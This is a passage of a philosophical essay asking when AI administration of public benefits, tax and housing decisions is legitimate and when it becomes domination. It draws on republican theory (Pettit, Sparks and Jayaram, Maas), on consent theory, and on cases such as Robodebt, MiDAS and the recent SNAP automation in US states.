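# AI administration of public institutions: what would make it legitimate rather than domination

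## What AI administration is and what legitimacy means

AI administration is the use of automated systems to make, or largely settle, the decisions that public bodies take about people. The systems range from decades-old software that applies fixed rules to agents built on large language models, and the decisions include food aid, tax audits and bail. Unlike a customer who dislikes a shop's software, a person who dislikes the state's cannot take a benefit claim or a tax return to a rival, so it matters whether the state has a right to govern people by these means or merely the power to do so. Philosophers call this right legitimacy, and they call one important way of lacking it domination.

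### One claim, step by step

A mother in Michigan who has lost shifts at work might apply for SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which gives low-income American households money for food. The federal government sets the main rules, and the states run the programme.

The state first has to gather facts. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, describe how an applicant fills in a form, attends a federally required interview, and shows an eligibility worker proof of income and residence. Machines already do much of the clerical work. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees the programme, gives examples including Kentucky software that scans documents and a New Mexico bot that copies a new address from a chatbot into the case file. Code for America's *Identifying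 Use Cases for AI in Medicaid Delivery* includes a proposal for a more ambitious tool that would use data matches and uploaded documents to fill in the caseworker's screen in advance, providing the information on which every later step depends.

Officials then choose which cases to examine more closely. Michigan's ordinary quality control picks almost 100 cases a month at random, according to the state health and human services department's page *Food Assistance Program Quality Control Reviews*. A random draw gives every household the same chance of review. Software can instead give each case a risk score, a number that ranks people or their files by the predicted chance of some problem, and direct officials to the highest-ranked cases.

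Applying the rules is partly arithmetic, which computers have done for decades. The harder part is deciding which category fits a person's messy circumstances, such as whether a worker quit for a reason the law accepts. Ho and colleagues cite a count of 3,600 separate requirements for unemployment insurance alone.

The next step is the decision, which SNAP regulations reserve for "merit" staff, civil servants whom the state hires on ability and shields from party pressure. Georgia's bot therefore prepares a renewal and flags any mismatch, then a merit worker certifies the renewal. Illinois lets its bot complete the process when a household's periodic report shows no change.

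If the state denies the application, it owes the applicant a notice with reasons. A template can produce one, and a language model can produce a more readable one, though its explanation may not describe what actually determined the result. She can then appeal, and software can assemble the record for the hearing. Enforcement comes last. State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate* explains that a household must repay any benefits the state overpaid. A computer can calculate this debt and send the demand before any official has looked at the file.

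### Kinds of system and degrees of delegation

Fixed-rule software carries out instructions that a person wrote. The same inputs give the same result, and a programmer can in principle point to the line of code responsible. With a learned model, developers supply past cases, and a training procedure finds the patterns in them that best predict an outcome, such as a payment error. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it can be no better than the records behind it. Agents built on language models read ordinary text and carry out tasks in several steps, such as looking up a wage record, writing to the employer and drafting a determination. They can handle a letter that no template covers, but they can also make up facts.

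In *Automatic Authorities*, a philosophical essay on power and computing, Lazar (2024) argues that it seldom matters which of these systems we call "AI", because simple statistics and deep neural networks raise the same moral questions. But he thinks that while software that follows pre-programmed rules may be only a tool of the people who installed it, a system may itself exercise power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale beyond their effective control. The label also affects what regulators require. The Food and Nutrition Service lets states adopt the familiar rule-following bots after notifying it, but requires prior approval for AI.

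How much a public body delegates to a system doesn't depend on how sophisticated the system is. Some systems advise an official, who then decides. Others produce a result that takes effect unless a human intervenes. In Texas, a bot compares death records with SNAP files and, on a perfect match, sends a notice of adverse action to a one-person household. If the record is wrong, the living recipient has to come forward to correct it. Still other systems decide alone. The Illinois bot that processes no-change reports does this, so although it is very simple, it has more independence than most machine-learning models in government.

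American law has not settled how far agencies may automate decisions. Ho and colleagues compare two pieces of guidance from the US Department of Labor. In January 2021 the department reserved the analysis of facts for eligibility decisions to merit staff and barred automated findings of fraud or overpayment. Its 2012 handbook, however, accepts systems that decide certain unemployment issues from the claimant's answers alone, provided the facts "lead to only one conclusion". Ho and colleagues conclude that this line would be very difficult to enforce, which seems right, since somebody must first judge that only one conclusion is possible.

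### What the old failures can show

Many of the best-documented disasters involved fixed-rule software. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed people for welfare debts it calculated by averaging their annual income. In Michigan, the unemployment agency's MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Ho and colleagues put its error rate at 93 per cent. Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, which draws on Proof News, traces that figure to a later state review of 22,000 fraud findings. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut home-care hours for thousands of disabled and elderly people. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

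These cases show that a government can do mass harm with software that uses no machine learning. The faults lay in the rules officials chose, the lack of testing, and leaving claimants to discover the mistake, all of which could happen with any technology. The cases are poor evidence of how often a learned model or an agent would err. An agent reading actual payslips might have noticed that averaging was wrong, but it might also have misread the payslips in ways that no one could reproduce. The cases also understate how hard it could be to challenge a learned model. De Liban eventually worked out the Arkansas algorithm on his own because it had rules he could find, but a model with billions of learned parameters may have no comparable rules for a lawyer to examine.

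### How far governments had gone by late 2026

Financial pressure drove much of the recent adoption of AI in the United States. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 will require most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 per cent or more to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of benefit costs. The federal government used to pay these costs in full. Blake reports that the national error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 per cent.

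Michigan was early to use AI to review SNAP cases. In March 2026, David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee about an AI tool that checks cases line by line before payment, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Within three months, the tool made 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 a review. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. In a records request that July, ACLU of Michigan (2026) quoted Knezek's ambition to "scan every single case in a perfect environment". The group also wants to know whether Michigan obtained the federal approval that AI tools require, as Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reported in August.

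Nevada has spent about $1 million on software that gives potential errors a risk score, West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all describe their tools as help for caseworkers, who still decide. The incentive has a worrying gap, however. The penalised error rate counts overpayments and underpayments to people on the programme, but not eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away. A separate measure covers those people, and Ho and colleagues note that states face no penalty for a bad score on it. A state could therefore improve its penalised error rate by being harder on everyone.

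The rule requiring a civil servant to make the final decision is under review. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a memo of 14 May, invites states to propose trials in which staff other than civil servants certify applicants. The memo addresses which people may certify applicants and does not permit machines to do so, but it loosens the main legal barrier between a bot's draft and a final decision.

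Unemployment offices in some places have gone further. Kansas replaced a system from the 1970s in 29 months, and its new platform includes "auto-adjudication", while staff handle the cases that need judgement. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), a trade-press summary of a report in Route Fifty, adds that about 90 per cent of people seeking help can now get it online and that training a new employee takes two weeks instead of eight. These are gains in service, but they don't measure how often the automated determinations are right. New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini on a narrower task, how applicants submit information when they start a claim.

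*AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Virginia cut permit processing times by nearly 80 per cent with the help of agents that scan regulatory documents. Finding regulations to remove is a different task from deciding whether a particular builder may build, so the figure is weaker evidence for AI administration than it first appears. The article also reports that Boston uses an Anthropic agent to analyse city data for policymakers, and that more than half of US federal agencies plan pilots with agents, while fewer than a third have oversight frameworks in place.

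The following evidence suggests that governments have mostly used AI to prepare and rank cases, and have handed over whole decisions only in narrow classes. The US Food and Nutrition Service's 2025 list consists mostly of status enquiries, address changes and reports that nothing has changed. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a New Zealand think-tank paper, cites a Canadian public register of 400 federal uses and a European analysis of 250 cases, in which most systems supported service delivery and few assisted policy decisions. AI use is also extending to supervision. In May 2026 the US health department announced that it would use ChatGPT and other tools to analyse audit reports from all 50 states (Swenson, 2026, *The Trump administration expands its use of AI*, Associated Press).

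### The case for automation

Any fair judgement of AI systems has to compare them with existing public offices, which often perform badly. In 2023, 45 per cent of SNAP denials were improper, meaning that the state had reached the wrong result or broken its own procedure, for instance by giving inadequate notice. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* presents research finding that one applicant in three fails because of the process rather than ineligibility. In unemployment insurance, federal auditors ask that three-quarters of a state's sampled determinations pass a quality check, but from 2010 to 2019 states met that standard only 52 per cent of the time.

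Delays also cause harm. Before the pandemic, about 90 per cent of first unemployment payments arrived within three weeks. That share then fell to nearly half, and around a tenth of early applicants waited more than 70 days. States could not solve the problem by hiring, because new adjudicators need weeks of training and experienced colleagues have to leave their usual work to train them. Software can handle a surge in claims at little extra cost per claim.

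Consistency is another attraction of AI administration. Two caseworkers can judge the same file differently, and one caseworker's judgment can vary with the time of day or if the claimant has a foreign name. An agency can test a program for this kind of bias by changing only the names on a thousand files and checking whether the results change, which it cannot do with an employee. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes, as happened when MiDAS falsely accused people.

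The case for automation is strongest where the facts are clear-cut. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* summarises an argument by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy for starting with tasks such as verifying a county's unemployment rate, then gradually extending AI to more complex ones. Ho and colleagues, who favour automation if agencies do it properly, say an agency should test whether the human or the automated process carries the greater risk of wrongly depriving people of benefits. Few states have published such tests, so the general case for automation remains better supported on speed than on accuracy.

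### Legitimacy, authority and the theories behind them

Suppose the tests came out well. Would that give the state the right to rule by machine? The answer depends on what legitimacy is.

Legitimacy gives an institution the right to exercise power over people. Authority is the narrower power to impose duties on them. When a benefits office orders a claimant to repay $900, it claims to create an obligation that she did not have the day before, and its authority is legitimate if she really does come to owe the money. Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that an institution has the right to rule. People can be wrong about whether an institution has that right. Many may approve of a secret system because nobody knows how it works, and an unpopular court may still have the right to give its judgment.

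Philosophers explain the right to rule in three ways. According to outcome theories, institutions earn it by ruling well. In Joseph Raz's well-known version, a directive binds me if following it lets me act better on the reasons I already have than relying on my own judgement would. According to procedural theories, the right comes from how decisions are made, typically under laws that citizens had an equal share in making and by officials who answer to those citizens. Mixed theories require something of each. David Estlund, for example, defends democracy as a procedure that people can accept from their different points of view and that also tends to reach correct decisions more often than chance would.

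Suppose a state agency lets a model decide SNAP applications without telling the legislature or the public, and improper denials fall from 45 in a hundred to five. An outcome theorist will say this strengthens the agency's right to decide. A proceduralist will reply that nobody with the authority to give the model this power did so, and that even an applicant it correctly refuses has a complaint. On a mixed view, the drop in improper denials is an excellent reason for the legislature to authorise the model but does not replace authorisation, and a legislative vote could not have made MiDAS legitimate when 93 per cent of its findings were false. Better engineering could in time fully satisfy the outcome theorist, but it does not by itself answer the proceduralist's objection.

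A person is dominated when another has uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices, whether or not they use it. A benefits claimant whose food money arrives in full and on time can still be dominated if neither she nor her fellow citizens have any control over the system that could stop the payments.

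## When public power becomes domination, and whether automation reduces it

The claimant who gets every payment on time and is still unfree resembles the slave with a kind master, a much older example. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive the Roman idea of liberty, uses that slave to test theories of freedom. The master never interferes, but Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree because he can do as he likes only while the master is willing to let him. Pettit therefore rejects the theory that freedom is the absence of interference, since it would count the slave as free.

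Officials who run benefits, taxes and policing hold a little of the master's power. Republicans, in the philosophical rather than the party sense, therefore have a reason to be interested in software, which has no wishes. Some have concluded that automating public offices would make people freer, even if the software made no better decisions than the staff it replaced.

### What turns power into domination

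In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that an agent dominates another's choice by having the power to interfere with it at will, or nearly so. Interfering means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the chooser about it, or credibly threatening any of these. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions, but good-naturedly lets her air them at election time, still dominates her choice because he can withdraw that latitude. Republicans traditionally call such power "arbitrary", by which Pettit means only that nobody checks it, not that its holder behaves badly.

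In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adapts Isaiah Berlin's image of a free choice as one in which every door in front of the chooser is open. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at his own discretion. Even if the doorkeeper leaves them all open, the chooser goes through only with his permission.

Only an agent can dominate, whether a person or an organised body such as a company or a state. Bad weather can also restrict people's choices, but it doesn't make them depend on anyone's goodwill. The agent must already have the power to interfere in others' choices and know that it does. The chance that somebody might one day acquire such power is a risk, which people should weigh by its probability, and Pettit does not count it as domination.

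Pettit is also concerned mainly with control over the basic liberties, not with every petty power. These liberties are the choices a person needs to live as an equal in her society, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts and getting hold of material resources. People have enough protection in these choices if they pass what he calls the eyeball test, meaning they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have good reason for fear, not on whether they feel it. Claimants may fear a clerk who can do nothing to them, or feel no fear of an official who could ruin them, so surveys of how they feel about an agency can't show whether it dominates them.

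### How a state can govern without dominating

A state interferes with everybody, so it can avoid domination only if the people control its interference. Pettit describes three kinds of power that the state must lose. Corralling power would let it keep people inside its borders, and a protected right to leave removes this power. Discriminatory power would let it deal with any individual as it pleased, without treating like cases alike. Citizens can curb this power with general, stable and public laws and with courts independent of the government. Discretionary power would let it impose whatever uniform laws it liked. Pettit relies on elections to counter this power, and on the freedom of any person or group to contest decisions in court, in the media or on the street.

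He then offers a test for the whole arrangement. Suppose the government builds a prison next to someone's home. If the system is working, she has good reason to regard this as tough luck and not as the result of ill will towards her or people like her. The system passes this tough-luck test even if some officials disliked her neighbourhood, as long as its proper procedure would have put the prison there anyway.

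Simpson (2017) objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to restrain its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit replies that the people control government as a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting and litigating, and have no plan for persecuting one person. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road avoid collisions together, but this gives them no joint power to attack cyclists. Pettit's reply depends heavily on constitutional limits, though. If voters could abolish one group's benefits by referendum, they would have the kind of plan that Pettit says they lack.

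Even good laws need people to apply them. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, draw from *On the People's Terms*, Pettit's book of 2012, four conditions under which an official's discretion doesn't dominate:

- People can contest the decision, and any abuse is punishable.
- The official is trusted, by "local standards of when trust is well-placed".
- Citizens share equally in influence over the laws that bind the official.
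- Those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept, or at least see as relevant.

A caseworker who refuses a grant under these conditions has still refused it, but the applicant can call it tough luck.

### The argument for replacing officials with software

Sparks and Jayaram doubt that the conditions are enough. They ask readers to imagine that citizens with equal influence have adopted the "reasonable suspicion" standard for police searches, for reasons everyone accepts, and have a way to complain. Because the standard is vague, the authorities reviewing a search will often defer to the officer. Anyone the officer stops still depends on what the officer chooses to do, just as someone under the kindly master depends on the master's choices, even though she may have no reason to suspect malice. They add that trust in officials is hard to secure in practice.

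Pettit could answer that somebody has to apply the law, since without enforcement citizens would be free to dominate one another, which would be worse. Sparks and Jayaram reject the premise that only people can do this. Software can apply the rules instead, they reply, and their argument for using it goes roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent with an uncontrolled power to interfere intentionally can dominate anyone.
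2. The rule of law reduces domination by binding officials to rules, but it leaves them discretion wherever a rule is vague or silent.
3. An automated system has neither a will nor intentions, so it cannot dominate.
4. Replacing an official's discretion with such a system therefore removes a source of domination and carries the rule of law further than officials can.

Sparks and Jayaram see other advantages in automation. Decisions would no longer vary from one official to the next, and people could plan around them if the system were transparent enough. Nobody would need to flatter an official or worry about the official's mood, which fits the eyeball test. They count red-light cameras, bail algorithms and machine-learning systems that look for tax evasion as automation, and say the reduction in human discretion matters, not the particular technology.

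This argument doesn't depend on software being more accurate or cheaper than people. Sparks and Jayaram would still see a gain in freedom if a caseworker and a program made the same mistakes at the same rate. But the third step shows only that the program doesn't dominate the claimant, and somebody else might still use it to dominate her.

### One claim under three systems

Suppose a tenant earns $1,800 a month, pays $1,200 in rent and applies for a housing supplement. Three systems would each pay her $300 a month, and they differ only in who could have decided otherwise.

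A law might let a caseworker award a tenant up to $400 "where hardship justifies it". If he awards her $300, she knows he could have awarded nothing, so she has a reason to be agreeable, accept inconvenient appointments and keep quiet about his lateness. His power shrinks if she can appeal to a tribunal that examines the award afresh. But if the tribunal defers to him whenever "hardship" could plausibly mean what he says it means, his power over her is largely uncontrolled, however kind he is.

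A statute sets a tenant's supplement by a fixed, published formula: half the amount by which her rent exceeds a third of her income. A third of her $1,800 income is $600, her rent exceeds that by $600, and half of the excess is $300. She can check this by hand. No one in the office can pay her less because he dislikes her, and she doesn't have to please anyone to get the full amount. The legislature can change the formula, but only in public and by a vote, and it answers to an electorate that includes her. If elections and courts work tolerably well, no one holds uncontrolled power over her supplement.

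Officials keep some discretion even here, because they may still have to decide whether money from the claimant's brother counts as income. The formula also makes no allowance for a child whose wheelchair requires a bigger flat, and no one in the office can make an exception. That may well be unjust, but it is a complaint against the legislature and doesn't show that the claimant is at the mercy of anyone in the office.

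Suppose the software and the arithmetic are the same, but the statute lets the minister change the fraction by order, with effect from midnight. Changing it from a half to a quarter would cut the tenant's supplement to $150. The minister has left the fraction alone for six years and intends to keep doing so. Every tenant's payment still depends on his will, even though no caseworker has any discretion and the program has no will of its own.

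In Pettit's terms, the caseworker's power is discriminatory and the minister's is discretionary, since the minister has to treat all tenants alike. That requirement gives tenants little protection if he can also add conditions, because a rule for "tenancies begun in March in the northern district" may apply to only a handful of people. Automation also increases his power. With 2,000 caseworkers, he would have to issue guidance, train staff and put up with some who were slow to comply, whereas software applies the new fraction to everyone that night.

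Sparks and Jayaram anticipate the objection that an automated system may merely transmit the will of those who design or install it. They first reply that people are better off under a general decision made in advance than under a new one in each case, and they quote Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, who says that people under public rules "can now at least know exactly where they stand". That is true of the tenant under the fixed formula, but under the minister's formula she knows where she stands only until midnight, when it may change. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows another limit to the reply, because its averaging rule spared people a caseworker's moods but left them exposed to whoever had chosen the rule.

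Their second, stronger reply is that automation reduces domination if the people's representatives or their delegates adopt the system, if citizens can contest its decisions, and if it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's lending algorithm would fail these conditions, because customers don't choose the bankers and the algorithm serves the bankers' interests. But the minister might formally meet the first condition, as the legislature's delegate, and the tenant could contest the sum in her own case but not the fraction. To exclude the minister's formula, the conditions would have to cover the power to alter a system as well as the decision to adopt it.

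Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, explains why the people behind a system hold power even when no single programmer seems to. She borrows the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition, under which one person has power over another who needs her action to reach a goal. A loan applicant needs an approval that only the bank can give, and the bank gives it through a system shaped by its managers, programmers and outside developers, so together they have power over her. If it is unclear whom to hold to account when a machine learning model rejects her application, nobody checks that power, and the conditions for domination exist.

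Maas treats domination as a matter of degree. It is worse when a loan applicant has no other bank to turn to, when more depends on the loan, and when no one is answerable for the result. A benefits agency has no competitors, and its claimants may need the money to eat, but a government can readily improve the agency's accountability. Maas recommends outside audits and wants the people affected to be able to challenge design decisions while the system is being built. In her dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), she and a co-author later caution that if developers may choose whom to invite and which suggestions to keep, participation is itself a favour they can withdraw.

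### Domination without a dominator

So far we have always traced the tenant's trouble to particular people, whether a caseworker, a minister or a team of developers. Some republicans think this search for a culprit is a mistake. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a sexist society who could overpower anyone in a park. The police will pursue him if he robs a man, but they may not take a woman seriously if he robs her. Gädeke concludes that he doesn't dominate the men, even though he could rob them too. In her view, the women are dominated because their society denies them the standing to do anything about him, and they lack that standing whether or not he comes to the park.

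Vincent Chiao similarly holds that the fundamental wrong of slavery is that the law declares the slave to be the master's inferior, not that the master might interfere.

Either view weakens the case for automation. Imagine two tenants whom a program wrongly refuses. One, whose sister is a solicitor, wins on appeal. The other speaks little of the official language, and staff assume that people like her cheat. Taking the caseworker's will out of the first decision does little for the second tenant, because nobody listens to her afterwards. Sparks and Jayaram concede that if Gädeke is right, republicans "would have no special reason to favor rule by automation".

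They answer with theories of social equality, on which hierarchy itself is objectionable. They use Paul Gowder's account of the rule of law, which requires officials to interpret rules in good faith, explain how they apply them, hear arguments in return, and draw only those distinctions among people that public reasons can justify. They argue that software can't act in bad faith, and that its designers can confine it to approved factors more reliably than a supervisor can confine a clerk. They also argue that no one ranks socially below a program, just as no one ranks below the dead legislators whose laws are still in force.

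This is a good answer to the worry about officials who twist the rules, but not to Chiao's worry, because a program will apply a rule that marks some people as inferior as consistently as it applies any other. Maas's dissertation discusses the system Dutch authorities used to handle childcare benefits, which tended to rate people without Dutch nationality as a higher fraud risk. A caseworker who refused to act on those ratings might have protected a few families.

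Pettit's own position is harder to classify than the dispute suggests. Sparks and Jayaram take the claim that only agents dominate from his 1997 book, but he lists the distinction between agential and structural domination among the ideas he introduced or clarified later. In his 2026 paper, domination still requires a dominator who knows its own power, and he still thinks a mugger can dominate his victim. But he accepts that people can suffer an injustice for which no one is to blame, as when a new technology makes their skills worthless. They then have a complaint against the state, which didn't cause the harm but can put it right. For a benefits agency, his view differs little in practice from Gädeke's, since both would tell the government to repair the claimant's standing as well as supervise its officials.

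In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the legal scholar John Danaher considers Hoye and Monaghan's version of the structural view, which fits computer networks better. They call mass surveillance "functionally agentless" because so many bodies take part, and so secretly, that no single one matters much. They want republicans to recognise power without an agent. Danaher is unconvinced, partly because he doubts the value of widening the theory to cover systems that nobody can control, and partly because Pettit already allows for group agents.

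Maas's dissertation goes further than any of them. She argues that everyone in a digital society is dominated by the innovators who might succeed next. She rejects the view that digital systems dominate only groups that were already oppressed, which would imply that a native Dutch parent assessed by the childcare system was not dominated. Her reason is that new technology can upset anyone's life, as ChatGPT did for teachers and scriptwriters. She thinks the root of digital domination is an economic order that lets companies release inventions before the public has any control over them.

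An innovator who might succeed next year has no power over anyone today, so by Pettit's standard this is only a risk of domination. The diagnosis also fits consumer products better than public administration, where an identifiable agency chose the system and can stop using it.

*Robotic Officials and Freedom as Non-Domination* (2026), an article in the Polish journal *Studia Politologiczne*, deals only with public administration. It introduces the term "algorithmic domination" for a structural dependence of citizens that arises from opaque systems, unequal power and limited opportunities to contest decisions. The inequality between a state and a claimant is probably permanent, but a legislature can make systems less opaque and decisions easier to contest. The published housing formula is hardly opaque, so the diagnosis is much more worrying for some automated systems than for others.

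### Judged by other people's records

The tenant could see how the published formula applied to her. Suppose the agency replaces it with a model trained on past tenants, which grants the supplement to applicants similar to those who kept their homes. Maas notes that such a model bases its decision about an applicant on what happened to other people. If most past applicants from a postcode were refused loans, a bank's model may learn to refuse the next applicant from there.

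Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found many real examples. They argue that the practice is presumptively illegitimate, so those who want to use it must justify it. Tafani, in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, says that the practice treats people like things and that no technical design choice can change this.

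But every general rule sorts people into classes. The housing formula treats all tenants with the same rent and income alike, and a caseworker who has met 500 tenants will also judge the next one by comparison with them. If classifying people were enough to dominate them, every law would involve domination.

De Zwart makes a more exact objection in *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*. He distinguishes systems that follow explicit rules from systems that reason from examples and draw their authority from statistical patterns. He argues that the second kind prevents citizens from sharing knowledge of why decisions come out as they do, passes political questions to technicians, and leaves people no practical way to contest the result. The tenant can dispute a finding that she earns $1,800, but she can hardly dispute a finding that she resembles people who lost their homes, because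 she doesn't know which resemblance counted. In republican terms, the harm comes from the loss of control, not from the classification.

Sparks and Jayaram say that designers can restrict a system to factors everyone accepts. That is enough for a formula, which also fixes how the factors combine, but it is a much weaker safeguard for a learned model. Everyone might accept postcode, income and length of tenancy as relevant, and the model could still combine them into a proxy for ethnicity that nobody chose or would accept.

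De Zwart concludes that public institutions should prefer rules, particularly when the stakes are high, and he sees promise in research that reduces complex models to simple ones. Tafani would presumably reply that using a short rule to predict people's conduct is still predicting it. De Zwart partly agrees, warning that rule-based algorithms may also fall short of democratic legitimacy because people are so unpredictable. Maas, however, thinks republicans might accept judgement by statistics if the person affected could effectively hold someone to account. Whether she and de Zwart disagree in practice depends on whether anyone can build an effective way to challenge a learned model. If nobody can, her condition also favours rules.

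### Whether software can be the dominator

In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram allow that people could properly blame an automated system if it were an advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but they call this scenario "remote from our present concerns". Since they published in January 2022, governments have begun to use AI agents, which choose some of their own steps towards a goal.

Whether such a system could dominate anyone depends on what counts as an agent. In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. His definition doesn't mention consciousness. His simplest example is a team of lifeguards with a set plan for each of a few emergencies, who would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim. An AI agent that reads a tenant's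 letter, looks up her wages and decides what to ask her landlord seems to meet this definition at least as well as the lifeguards do. A spreadsheet that computes half of $600 doesn't meet it, because it has no goal.

The definition may be too broad, because a thermostat could arguably satisfy it. Pettit's other requirement, that a dominator know its own power, is more demanding. An AI agent's instructions may list the actions it can take, including stopping a payment, and it can use that list to plan. It is unclear whether this amounts to knowing its power, and Pettit, who is writing about people and groups, doesn't address this question.

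Others are more willing to call software an agent, though not always for good reasons. Danaher says that government by algorithm meets some of the conditions of agency. Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, describes an arbitrary power relation between the AI and the person subject to it. One reason she gives is that an algorithmic system changes its state depending on whom it deals with, but this is also true of a ticket machine. She later says that talk of technology as a dominating agent is shorthand for the people and institutions around it. The shorthand reading is safer for most systems now in use.

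The argument for automation does not fully apply to AI agents, even if they have no will. Sparks and Jayaram said automation would improve on human administration by removing both will and discretion. A fixed formula does this, but an agent that decides whether a tenant's letter amounts to "hardship" still has discretion, because it chooses among outcomes the law permits, as the caseworker did. Its choices may vary with the letter's wording, as the caseworker's varied with his mood, so the tenant has a new reason to phrase her letter carefully.

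An agency that gives software this kind of latitude therefore has to meet the conditions Pettit set for human officials. Some of them apply easily to software, since people can contest an AI agent's decision and can have good or bad grounds for trusting it. The condition that abuse be punishable is harder to apply. There is no obvious way to punish a program, so the penalty would have to fall on the officials who deployed it.

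## Consent and legal authority

Officials who deployed such a program can argue that the claimant agreed to it when she filled in the form and ticked the box, so the state is only using a power that she accepted. Republican thinkers have long distrusted this argument, because a man who sells himself into slavery has consented and still has a master. But consent is the best-known account of how anyone could acquire a right to rule free people, and an agency seems to rely on it when it makes applicants accept its terms before they can ask for money.

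### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

John Locke gave consent theory its classic form in the *Two Treatises of Government* of 1689. He argued that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody can gain political power over them without their agreement. An immigrant who swears an oath to her new country clearly gives actual consent. Most people never do this, but Locke wanted to show that they were bound too, so he argued that anyone who enjoys part of a government's territory, whether by owning land there, lodging for a week or travelling on the highway, tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as they do so.

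David Hume thought it absurd to claim that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to leave his country. He compared the claim to saying that a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

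In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons set out when silence counts as consent. In his example, a chairman tells his board that he is moving the next meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the change binds them all. Simmons thinks their silence counts as consent because the members know the chairman is asking for it, have a definite time in which to object, know when that time ends, can object easily, and will suffer nothing terrible if they do. Living in a country meets hardly any of these conditions. He concluded that most citizens have no general duty to obey their state, although they often have other good reasons to do what the law requires.

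Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, agree that legitimacy can't require explicit consent, since so few people give it. One alternative they discuss is hypothetical consent, which depends on what reasonable people would or could accept. The philosopher John Christman, for example, asks whether citizens would be "understandably alienated" from a political principle after reflecting on it in light of their own values.

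Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments from hypothetical consent because a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A woman who would have lent her car if a neighbour had asked still has a complaint when he takes it without asking. Hypothetical consent may show that an automated system is fair, or that people have good reason to put up with it, but it doesn't show that anyone gave the agency permission.

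### A claimant who cannot refuse

A man with $60 in the bank might apply for unemployment benefit online and find that he can't submit the form until he ticks a box agreeing to let an automated system decide his claim. Ticking the box is express consent, whereas Locke's traveller consented only tacitly, by using the road. But Simmons's last test, that refusing must not have very harmful consequences, applies to express consent too, and this man can't pay his rent if he refuses.

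Consent can be valid even when a person badly needs what is offered. A patient with a burst appendix may die without surgery, but her signature still gives the surgeon permission to operate. If the hospital will operate only if she also joins a drug trial, however, her signature on the trial form is worth very little, because the hospital has used her need for surgery to get her to agree to the trial. The claimant's box is like the trial form, because the law already entitles him to the benefit if he meets its conditions, and the agency has added a condition of its own.

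An obvious remedy is to let people choose a human decision-maker. German tax law allows something close to this. Taxpayers can use a special section of the tax return to ask that an official deal with their case, which takes it out of the fully automated procedure (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer 2026, *Germany*).

Whether people can really choose a human over the program depends on what they lose by doing so. If the program answers in two days and a human takes nine weeks, a man with only $60 will choose the program, and we can infer little from his choice about what he accepts. For him to have a real choice, the human route would have to apply the same rules, take about as long, and not make him look as if he has something to hide. An agency that automated because it couldn't hire enough staff may struggle to offer that, unless few people ask for it.

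Even if opting out carried no disadvantage, a person who chose the program would be accepting one way of applying the rules, not necessarily the rules themselves or the state's right to make them. An agency also can't offer the choice everywhere. If people could opt out of fraud checks, those with the most to hide would do so first.

Disability groups in Australia have asked for automation to be ruled out in some cases rather than left to individual choice. People with Disability Australia's *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026) recommends this where a decision would remove income or supports essential to someone's health, where the case is complex, and where the person cannot understand the explanation of how the system works. Consent is weakest in the first and last cases, because the person would have the most to lose by refusing or wouldn't know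 what she was agreeing to.

### Permission from a legislature

In practice, states base their power over benefits on law. An elected legislature decides what officials may do, and the claimant has a say as a voter even though she has none as an applicant.

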